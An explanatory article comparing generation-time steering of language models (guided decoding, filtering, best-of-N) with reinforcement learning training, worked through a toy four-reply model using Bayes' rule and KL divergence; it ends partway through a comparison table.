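# Steering language models at generation time compared with training them by reinforcement learning

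## Language models as probability distributions, and two ways to change what they say

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by drawing from those probabilities. Its developers usually want a narrower range of outputs than it produces by default, such as friendly replies or correct answers to mathematics problems. They can intervene while the model generates, using a second model that shifts the choice of words or a filter that discards bad outputs. This leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. They can also change the weights, most often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

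Researchers disagree about how different steering and RL training are. Some see both as attempts to compute the original model's distribution narrowed to text with the wanted property, and think RL terminology only obscures this. Others think RL is the right description of how a model becomes useful, and that it achieves things clever sampling cannot. Much of the argument is about probability, and an example with four possible replies is enough to follow most of it.

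### Tokens, texts and temperature

Language models read and write tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most current chatbots, uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a very large collection of text. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that a model that imitates internet text well also reproduces its insults and falsehoods.

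The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a toy model has only four possible replies to a message, each two tokens long. The first token is "Oh" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. The token after "Oh" is "lovely" with probability 0.2 or "no" with probability 0.8. The token after "Well" is "now" with probability 0.6 or "then" with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens in each reply gives 0.1 for "Oh lovely", 0.4 for "Oh no", 0.3 for "Well now" and 0.2 for "Well then". These add up to one, so the toy model is a distribution over whole replies as well as a predictor of next tokens. It will serve as the base model, meaning the model before any steering or RL training.

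A decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that such deterministic rules often produce repetitive and overly predictable language. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after narrowing the list to the k most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p).

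Temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, the toy model's probability of "no" after "Oh" rises from 0.8 to 0.94; at temperature 2 it falls to 0.67. Temperature therefore moves probability towards or away from tokens that were already likely. It carries no information about friendliness, and in the toy model a lower temperature makes "Oh no" more common. Making replies friendlier requires a second signal.

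### Putting a number on friendliness

The simplest such signal is an attribute classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has some attribute. The attribute can be nearly anything. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used the formality of translations, the topic of a passage, and whether a line of verse scans, rhymes and ends a sentence.

Many qualities are hard to label as present or absent, and for those developers train a reward model, which gives each text a number on an open scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number r, and its training assumes that

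P(reply A beats reply B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 1 between two rewards then means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher one, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The human choices that the rewards are based on are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two of the best-known projects of this kind, in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

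A classifier and a reward model are closer than they look, since the logarithm of a classifier's probability can itself serve as a reward.

### Conditioning on an attribute

Given a base model and an attribute classifier, probability theory has a definite answer to the question of what "the same model, but friendly" should mean. The chance that the model produces x and that x has the attribute a can be written in two ways, as p(x) × P(a | x) or as P(a) × p(x | a). Setting them equal and dividing by P(a) gives Bayes' rule:

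p(x | a) = p(x) × P(a | x) / P(a), where P(a) = Σₓ p(x) × P(a | x).

Since P(a) is the same for every text, p(x | a) is proportional to p(x) times P(a | x). Conditioning multiplies each text's original probability by the probability that the text has the attribute, then divides by P(a) so that the results sum to one. This gives the target distribution, which a steering method tries to sample from.

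For the toy model, suppose that the classifier gives the four replies the following chances of coming across as friendly.

| Reply | Base probability | Chance of friendly | Product | Conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh lovely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.237 |
| Oh no | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| Well now | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.395 |
| Well then | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.263 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.38 | 1 |

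The base model produces a friendly reply with probability 0.38, and dividing each product by 0.38 gives the last column. "Oh no" drops from the most likely reply to the least likely. The probability of "Oh lovely" more than doubles, but it is still not the most likely reply because the base model rarely produces it. "Well now" and "Well then" have the same friendliness score, so their probabilities stay in the ratio of three to two. The main attraction of conditioning is that it changes the relative probabilities of two replies only when their scores for the attribute differ.

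Conditioning also changes the distribution fairly mildly when the classifier is uncertain. The average friendliness score of a reply rises from 0.38 to 0.55, still well below 1, because half of the evidence in the table comes from replies that the classifier rates as equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. Conditioning is stricter with an all-or-nothing attribute, such as the absence of swear words. Every text with a swear word gets probability zero, and the probabilities of all other texts increase by the same factor.

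### How far the distribution has moved

Any method that changes a model's output needs some measure of how much it has changed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) ),

the average, over texts drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more likely q makes them than p does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

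KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the conditioned toy model from the base model is 0.24, while that of the base model from the conditioned one is 0.31. The difference can be much larger. If a model always answers "Oh lovely", its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, but the base model's divergence from it is infinite, because the base model sometimes produces replies to which the other model assigns zero probability.

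Training methods differ in which order of the KL divergence they use, and the order affects what the model learns. Minimising KL(target ‖ model) averages over the target's texts and heavily penalises missing any of them, so the model tends to spread its probability across them all. Minimising KL(model ‖ target) averages over the model's own outputs. This penalises outputs outside the target but only lightly penalises missing part of it, so the model can settle on a few good texts. Lambert matches the first order to supervised training on a fixed set of examples and the second to RL.

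### Why exact conditioning is out of reach

The arithmetic for the table above was quick because the table had only four rows. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different replies of twenty tokens, which is a short reply. That is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can add up P(a) over all of them.

Averaging the classifier scores of a thousand sampled texts gives an estimate of P(a) without the full sum. This supplies the divisor, but it doesn't provide a way to generate text conditioned on the attribute. To do that one token at a time, a model would need to calculate, for every candidate next token, how likely the attribute is across all possible continuations, which requires another enormous sum at every step.

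One exact procedure is to draw a complete text from the base model, keep it with a probability equal to its classifier score, and otherwise discard it and draw again. If the scores are right, the kept texts follow the conditioned distribution exactly. In the toy model, 38 draws out of 100 are kept, which is tolerable. But for an attribute that one text in a million has, the procedure needs about a million draws per reply. Yang and Klein set it aside because, although trivial in principle, it could be very inefficient in practice. Practical methods therefore approximate the conditioned distribution. Some use the beginning of a text to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. Others, such as best-of-N, draw a fixed number of texts and keep the best one. A developer can also train a new set of weights to resemble the target distribution, but this can lose further accuracy because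 there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the target exactly.

### Changing the weights

In the language of RL, the model is a policy, its outputs are actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. RL from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models in three steps, which Lambert illustrates with InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method ChatGPT inherited. The developers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collected human comparisons of outputs for 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them. Finally they ran RL on 31,000 prompts, with the model generating replies and the reward model scoring them. The quantity that this last step maximises is usually

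average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model),

where "base model" means the instruction-tuned model from which the RL started. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, and the number β sets how much drift a given gain in reward may buy. The general name for this is KL-regularised RL.

The reinforcement learning step in InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares the reward a reply received with the reward predicted by a value model, an additional network that estimates the eventual reward from an unfinished text. It makes tokens more likely when the reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. To keep training stable, PPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, often around 20%, that token gets no further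 push from the current batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, saves memory by dropping the value model. The model being trained answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

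RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a computer can run. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a short script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of unit tests, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also lists theorem provers. Developers run the model on the same problems many times and reinforce the attempts that pass. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first prominent models built this way. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) says GRPO has become "a standard choice" for this training.

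### Three positions

Some researchers prefer to steer a fixed model. Yang and Klein want to control the attribute without changing the rest of p(x), since a formal translation is worthless if it loses the meaning of the original. Retraining on formal text tends to bring in that text's other peculiarities. Steering needs only the base model's output probabilities, and a developer can later switch to a bigger model with the same vocabulary and keep the classifier used for steering. Wang and colleagues also favour steering, on grounds of efficiency, and predict a general shift towards controlling models at generation time.

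Korbak and colleagues object to the theory behind RL training, not to changing the weights. They argue that RL with a KL penalty is one way to approximately condition the base model on the evidence the reward supplies, and that guided decoding and filtering are others. On this view, choosing the target distribution and reaching it are separate problems, and RL helps only with the second.

The remaining position is that a language model is literally a policy, meaning a decision-maker. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) formulates text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of RL. In the usual token-level version, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Lambert concedes that ordinary RLHF is a very limited decision problem, because each episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reward arrives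 only at the end. The problem is richer when a model calls tools, runs code and browses the web, because the results affect what it must do next. Lambert argues for RL mostly on the practical grounds that it keeps outperforming simpler methods, though nobody can say exactly why.

Conditioned on friendliness, the toy model still produces all four replies, with an average score of 0.55. If it were instead trained only to maximise that score as a reward, with no KL penalty, it would always answer "Oh lovely" and average 0.9.

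## Steering each word with an attribute classifier

Guided decoding approximates conditioning on an attribute one token at a time. Before drawing each token, it uses a second, usually much smaller model to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the attribute, because summing over all continuations is impossible. It then raises or lowers the base model's token probabilities accordingly.

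Steering with a classifier should change only one property of the text. Yang and Klein tested this on a model that translates transcribed Spanish conversations into English, which they wanted to make more formal. When they passed the translations through a rewriting model fine-tuned on formality data, the average formality score from a separate classifier rose from 0.45 to 0.96. But the translations lost much of their meaning, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, fell from 17.0 to 7.9. Steering with a classifier raised formality only to 0.51, while BLEU rose slightly to 18.0. This small gain in formality might not satisfy someone who badly needed formal English.

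Steering can use output probabilities alone, so it is possible even when a model's owner keeps the weights secret. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 this way, although OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. A developer can also combine classifiers for different attributes, so someone who has one for formality and one for topic doesn't need to train a third for formal text on that topic.

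### Bayes' rule at each token

Yang and Klein's method is FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation. Its derivation applies Bayes' rule to a single token. Let s be the text so far, t a candidate next token and a the attribute. The probability that t comes next and that the finished text has the attribute is equal to both sides of

P(t | s) × P(a | s, t) = P(a | s) × P(t | s, a).

Dividing by P(a | s) gives the probability that guided decoding needs:

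P(t | s, a) = P(t | s) × P(a | s, t) / P(a | s).

The base model supplies P(t | s). The term P(a | s, t) is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if t comes next. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so FUDGE can ignore it, multiply the two probabilities for each candidate, and rescale the products to sum to one.

If the classifier's forecasts are right, steering each token this way samples whole texts from exactly the conditioned distribution. The forecast after each token is the divisor at the next, so multiplying the per-token probabilities cancels the intermediate forecasts and leaves p(x) × P(a | x) / P(a).

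The toy model with four replies shows the cancellation. After "Oh", the base model continues with "lovely" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time. "Oh lovely" has a 0.9 chance of being friendly and "Oh no" has a 0.1 chance, so the forecast after "Oh" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The forecast after "Well" is 0.5, because both continuations score 0.5. The base model starts with each word half of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the forecasts gives 0.13 and 0.25, which rescale to 0.342 for "Oh" and 0.658 for "Well". After "Oh", the same calculation gives "lovely" a probability of 0.692 and "no" 0.308. "Oh lovely" then has probability 0.342 × 0.692 = 0.237, the same as when Bayes' rule was applied to whole replies.

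### Learning the forecast

FUDGE estimates the forecast with a prefix scorer, a classifier that reads an unfinished text and predicts the attribute of the finished one. To train it, Yang and Klein take complete, labelled texts, cut each one after every token, and give every fragment the label of the whole text. In the toy model, a thousand replies starting with "Oh" would include about 200 copies of "Oh lovely", 180 of them labelled friendly, and 800 of "Oh no", 80 of them labelled friendly. The fragment "Oh" would therefore be labelled friendly 260 times, so a well-trained scorer would learn to output 0.26.

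The scorer learns that number only if its training texts come from the base model. If "lovely" and "no" were equally common after "Oh" in those texts, it would learn 0.5. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. For formality, they used labelled sentences from another source, so the scorer learned how those sentences tend to continue, which may differ from how the translation model would continue them. Changing the base model causes the same mismatch. The old scorer will still run if the new model has the same tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, but it will predict the old model's continuations.

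Scoring every candidate for the next token would take tens of thousands of evaluations, so FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable under the base model and drops the rest. To combine several attributes, it adds the log of each attribute's predicted probability to the log of the base probability, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. This is correct when the attributes are independent given the text so far.

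### The couplet test

Poetry is a demanding test because a program can check the result. Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had a language model write a second line in iambic pentameter (ten syllables with every second one stressed) that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained separate prefix scorers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so success depended on combining the three scorers.

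Their comparison included PPLM, a steering method from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar data. In the table, perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text. The grammar score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a line is grammatical.

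| Source of the second line | Success | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Shakespeare's score mostly reflects a narrow checker, which rejects loose rhymes, elided syllables and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary. The comparison between FUDGE and fine-tuning is more informative. FUDGE succeeded about twice as often, and one of its successes shows why forecasting helps. Shakespeare's line ended in "fear", and FUDGE completed the couplet with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the seventh syllable, "clear" would already have rhymed but left the line two syllables short of ten. FUDGE added "pretty" first, which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

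FUDGE's lines were also less fluent than the base model's, with a lower grammar score and a perplexity of 70.9 against 44.3. Some loss of fluency would be expected even with exact conditioning, because GPT-2 hardly ever writes correct couplets and so assigns them low probability. The experiment can't separate that loss from any caused by errors in the scorers, so it doesn't prove that the approximation was poor.

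PPLM's zero is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor. Those classifiers used the base model's last hidden layer as input, while FUDGE's used the text itself. Yang and Klein suspect that information about sound is hard to extract from the last layer. PPLM did much better on topic control, where classification was easier. People judged 45% of its passages to be on topic, compared with 74% of FUDGE's.

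### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

PPLM steers by changing a model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and leaves the weights unchanged. The model stores some activations for every token it has processed and uses them to predict the next token. At each step, PPLM runs the model forward and scores the result with an attribute model. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the stored activations would most increase the score. After three to ten small moves in that direction, it recomputes the next-token probabilities and draws a token.

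Without constraints, these moves soon produce nonsense that the attribute model rates highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to the gradient and blend the steered probabilities with the original ones before sampling each token. Their attribute models are tiny, either a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier. The sentiment classifier's gradient takes only the next token into account, so PPLM, unlike FUDGE, does not predict whether the finished text will have the desired attribute.

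Human judges rated 11.1% of unsteered GPT-2 passages as on topic, compared with 46.9% when PPLM changed the model's activations, while average fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Steering for sentiment raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6% but reduced fluency more, from 3.54 to 2.79. Drawing several unsteered passages and keeping the one that the classifier rated highest did about as well on sentiment, at 41.5%, with no loss of fluency, but reached only 15.8% for topics. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the base model produces the attribute unprompted, since selection can only pick from what the model has already written. Using both techniques together raised sentiment accuracy to 73.7%.

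Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a cheaper way to score every candidate. Their second model is a class-conditional language model, which takes a label such as "positive" or "negative" and predicts text of that kind. Running it once with each label gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a classifier:

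P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / ( P(text | positive) + P(text | negative) ).

GeDi needs two runs to score all the candidate tokens, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each. GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM.

Comparing the labels also cancels out whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a sentiment model on film reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters. When the model generated text directly, it tended to continue them as film reviews. When it guided GPT-2 XL, the results still read like books and had the intended tone, because words such as "cinematic" are common in both good and bad reviews.

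DExperts uses two fine-tuned language models, an "expert" trained on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite attribute. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. DExperts adds α times the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits to the base model's logits, which is the same as

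new probability ∝ P(t | s) × ( P_expert(t | s) / P_anti-expert(t | s) )^α.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues first discard the tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, so the experts cannot bring back a token that makes no sense in context.

Even with α equal to 1, DExperts differs from Bayes' rule. Its ratio measures how much a token changes the odds of the attribute, meaning the probability that the text has the attribute divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each token's probability by the probability of the attribute given that token. Odds and probability are nearly the same when the attribute is unlikely, but a probability cannot exceed 1, while odds have no upper limit. DExperts can therefore favour a word strongly associated with the attribute much more than Bayes' rule would.

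### Turning up the strength

Exact conditioning is often too mild for developers, so most methods have a setting that makes the guidance stronger. The usual one raises the forecast to a power ω:

new probability ∝ P(t | s) × P(a | s, t)^ω.

This is the base model when ω is 0 and Bayes' rule when ω is 1. Krause and colleagues use values above 1 and also delete candidates that their classifier rates poorly. Liu and colleagues set α to 2.0 for reducing toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. Yang and Klein note that changing the weight would be trivial in FUDGE, but they choose not to for couplets because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

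For whole texts, a strength of 2 still has a clear meaning. Suppose two readers judge each reply independently, and each finds it friendly with the probability in the classifier's table. Conditioning on both finding it friendly multiplies the reply's base probability by the square of the classifier's score. Guided decoding instead squares the forecast at each token, which gives a different distribution over replies even when the forecasts are perfect.

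| Reply | Conditioned | Score squared for whole replies | Forecast squared at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh lovely | 0.237 | 0.386 | 0.203 |
| Oh no | 0.105 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Well now | 0.395 | 0.357 | 0.472 |
| Well then | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.315 |

Squaring the scores of whole replies makes "Oh lovely" the most likely reply, as intended, but squaring at each token makes it less likely than ordinary conditioning does. The forecast after "Oh" is low because "Oh no" is so common, and squaring that forecast lowers the probability of every reply that starts with "Oh", including the friendliest one. So when a developer turns up the strength, neither Bayes' rule nor the two-reader story describes the resulting distribution.

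In real models, fluency also drops sharply beyond some critical strength. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this attribute collapse and illustrates it with a positive continuation of "The painting". A positive language model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, and a negative one gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Bayes' rule turns these into scores of 0.91 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", so guidance at strength 1 multiplies the probability of "good" relative to "of" by 2.4. At strength 2 the factor is 5.9. With the ratio that DExperts uses, it is about 17 at strength 1 and 278 at strength 2. Strong guidance therefore pushes out ordinary words such as "of", which carry no sentiment but hold sentences together.

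Zhong and colleagues compress the two models' probabilities before applying Bayes' rule, which narrows the gap between "good" and "of" to a factor of 1.4. In a sentiment test on GPT-2 Medium, their method reached 96.8% accuracy with a perplexity of 26.7. DExperts and GeDi had similar accuracy, but their perplexities were 52.0 and 169.9. The compressed numbers are no longer probabilities from either model, so the method gains fluency by moving further from Bayes' rule.

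Perplexity can miss this kind of collapse. Yang and Klein also tested a crude method that adds a fixed bonus to each word on a topic list. It often got stuck repeating words from the list, and one passage on politics ended in a long run of the word "imports". Its average perplexity was 33.8, better than the unsteered model's 37.1, because repetition is easy to predict. But human raters gave it 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.11 for the unsteered model.

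FUDGE has a strength setting for topics too, although it is derived differently. Yang and Klein define a text as on topic if it contains λ words chosen at random from a topic list, so each word's expected contribution to the sum of log-probabilities grows with λ. Raising λ from 2 to 8 increased the average number of related words per passage, excluding those on the original list, from 0.49 to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

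### Where the approximation fails

Errors in the prefix scorer are the most basic problem. Suppose the toy model's scorer gives 0.5 to both "Oh" and "Well" but scores complete replies correctly. A classifier that judged only the words so far could easily make this mistake, since neither word is friendly or unfriendly by itself. The two openings then keep their equal base probabilities. As a result, "Oh lovely" gets 0.346 instead of the 0.237 that exact conditioning gives, "Oh no" gets 0.154 instead of 0.105, "Well now" gets 0.3 instead of 0.395, and "Well then" gets 0.2 instead of 0.263. Correct scores at the second token cannot fix this, because the first word has already been chosen and they affect only which word follows it.

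The faulty version produces friendlier replies than exact conditioning, with an average score of 0.58 compared with 0.55. It does this by moving further from the base model (a KL divergence of 0.28, compared with 0.24). The worse approximation would therefore score higher in an experiment that measured only friendliness, so a fair test must also measure how the rest of the text changes.

Dropping candidates also causes errors, because a token outside the base model's top 200 gets probability zero however much it would help. This mattered little in the topic experiment. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 candidates increased the average number of related words per passage from 0.54 to 0.59, and raising it to 400 added only another 0.02. The limit should matter more when the attribute depends on words that the base model rarely uses, such as the vocabulary of a specialised field.

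Multiplying forecasts gives the wrong probability when attributes depend on each other, which can happen even if they look independent. The two readers judge each finished reply separately, but when only "Oh" has been written, their verdicts are linked because both depend on whether "lovely" or "no" comes next. The chance that both will find the reply friendly is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17, but multiplying their separate forecasts gives 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. Words on a topic list have the same problem, since a passage that mentions an orbit is more likely to mention a rocket. Yang and Klein acknowledge that independence may be an imperfect assumption for topic words. They had better reason to expect metre, rhyme and sentence endings to be roughly independent.

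### Guided decoding since 2025

Recent work has tried to improve the forecast or avoid needing one. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) forecasts with a hidden Markov model instead of the language model. This is a simpler model in which text comes from a chain of unseen states. With a classifier that works on individual tokens, this makes it possible to compute the sum over all continuations. The forecast is exact for the simpler model, so its error depends on how closely that model matches the base model.

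*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) still uses FUDGE's original method, applying it to headlines that should attract readers without misleading them. A scorer estimates how much each candidate token makes the headline look like clickbait, and a weighted penalty lowers that token's probability. The weight is another strength setting that a developer has to tune.

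Prefix scorers can also predict a reward. Controlled Decoding trains one in advance and leaves the base model frozen. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) uses RL to train the component that adjusts decoding. The language model's weights still don't change, so steering a fixed model can still involve RL.

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a second model is worth using, since outside guidance requires extra resources and can make text less fluent. It instead compares predictions from different layers of the same model, using arithmetic similar to that of DExperts. At each token, it identifies one layer associated with toxic output and one associated with safe output, then shifts the final probabilities away from the toxic pattern. On Qwen2 7B, the average share of safe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 42%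 to 58%, though fluency still fell a little, from 7.82 to 7.49 on the paper's scale. Because the method has no attribute classifier, it has no conditioned distribution to match and can be judged only by its results.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, instead of changing the next-token probabilities directly. They make small random changes to the embeddings, generate a completion for each change, and use a toxicity scorer to rate the completions. From the ratings they estimate which direction lowers toxicity, then move the embeddings that way, usually in fewer than four steps, stopping as soon as the score drops below 0.5. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B, they report that this usually gave the best balance of toxicity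 and fluency, ahead of two newer guided-decoding methods, RAD and SASA. Those tests used completions of only 20 tokens and a temperature of 0.1, at which a model almost always picks its most probable token. Because the scorer rates finished completions, the method doesn't have to predict toxicity from unfinished text, but the model must write several completions to each prompt before it settles on one.

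## Filtering complete and partial outputs

A filter can use a classifier to score each finished text and discard those that score too low. Scoring a finished text is easier than predicting how an unfinished one will turn out, as guided decoding must, but the model may have to generate many texts for each one it returns. Some filters act earlier, dropping unfinished texts that look unpromising and copying those that look better.

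### Rejection sampling and thresholds

Rejection sampling keeps each finished text with a probability equal to its classifier score and otherwise draws again. The accepted texts follow the conditional distribution exactly because filtering multiplies each text's original probability by its score, as Bayes' rule requires. The toy model writes "Oh lovely" on 10% of draws and the filter accepts 90% of those, so 9% of all draws end as an accepted "Oh lovely". Ignoring the rejected draws then divides that 9% by P(a), the share of all draws that are accepted.

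Getting an accepted text takes an average of 1/P(a) draws. That is a million draws for a one-in-a-million attribute but only 2.63 in the toy model, where fewer than one reply in a hundred takes more than ten. Korbak and colleagues call this kind of filter the simplest way to simulate an aligned model at generation time.

A reward that can exceed 1 can't serve directly as an acceptance probability. To favour texts in proportion to a positive score, a developer must first divide the score by an upper limit on its value. If that limit is higher than necessary, the method is still exact but rejects more samples than it needs to. If no upper limit is known, exact rejection sampling isn't available, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

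Many practical filters instead reject every text that scores below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the toy filter always rejects "Oh no" and always accepts the other three replies, whose probabilities become 0.167 for "Oh lovely", 0.5 for "Well now" and 0.333 for "Well then". This is also exact conditioning, but on the score meeting the threshold rather than on the reply being friendly. The filter removes every "Oh no", although one in ten comes across as friendly, and keeps every "Well now", although half come across as unfriendly. The two kinds of filter agree only when every classifier score is 0 or 1 and correct, which is nearly true of a check for listed swear words.

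The threshold also moves the distribution further from the base model than conditioning on friendliness does. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a share w of the base model's texts passes, the KL divergence from the base model is log(1/w), and it takes 1/w draws on average to get a text that passes. In the toy model w is 0.6, so the divergence is 0.51, about twice the 0.24 from conditioning. The average friendliness score is barely different, at 0.57 with the threshold and 0.55 with conditioning.

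### Best-of-N

Both of these filters can run for a long time if acceptable texts are rare. Best-of-N instead generates a fixed number of texts, N, and delivers the one with the highest score. With N = 2, the toy model delivers "Oh no" only if both draws are "Oh no", which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It delivers "Oh lovely" if at least one draw is "Oh lovely", which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The remaining 0.65 is split between the two replies that score 0.5. If ties are broken at random, the split keeps their original ratio of three to two, giving 0.39 and 0.26.

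These numbers look similar to conditioning, but best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the classifier gave "Oh no" 0.49 and "Oh lovely" 0.51, with the other two still at 0.5. Conditioning would then leave the base model almost unchanged, since the scores hardly distinguish the replies. Best-of-2 would behave exactly as before. As N grows, it delivers "Oh lovely" nearly every time, whereas the conditioned distribution still contains all four replies. A larger N can also make outputs worse when the score is flawed, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

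Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula above comes from ranking all possible texts by score and describing each draw by its percentile, a number u between 0 and 1. A draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any percentile. The highest of N draws has probability density N × u^(N−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that density. Because the derivation treats percentiles as continuous, it is exact only in the idealised case where no two texts tie and no single text has a noticeable probability.

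Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. For the toy model with N = 2, it gives 0.19, while the true divergence is 0.15. With N = 100 it gives 3.6, but the true value can't exceed log 10, or 2.3, because by then the model is repeating a reply it originally produced a tenth of the time.

The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely text. If that probability is one in a million and N is 16, the error is below 0.0005, so the formula is accurate for long, open-ended replies. It is less accurate for questions with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues found it loose at around 20 draws when they asked an instruction-tuned Gemma 9B for the capital of France. Studies that use the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N has drifted for a given gain in reward.

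Best-of-N also compares well with a threshold if the aim is to stay near the base model. It gets more reward for the same KL divergence, although a threshold gets more reward for the same computation. A threshold that passes a quarter of all texts needs four draws on average. If there are no ties, its output beats a fresh draw from the base model 87.5% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.39. Best-of-4 wins at most 80% of the time, but its divergence is at most 0.64. A threshold loose enough to have a divergence of 0.64 would win about 74% of the time.

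Developers can bring best-of-N closer to conditioning by choosing one of the N texts at random, with probability proportional to its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This is a form of importance sampling, and the distribution of the chosen text approaches the conditioned distribution as N grows.

| Reply | Conditioned on friendliness | Threshold of 0.5 | Best of 2 | Weighted pick from 2 |
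|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh lovely | 0.237 | 0.167 | 0.19 | 0.146 |
| Oh no | 0.105 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.235 |
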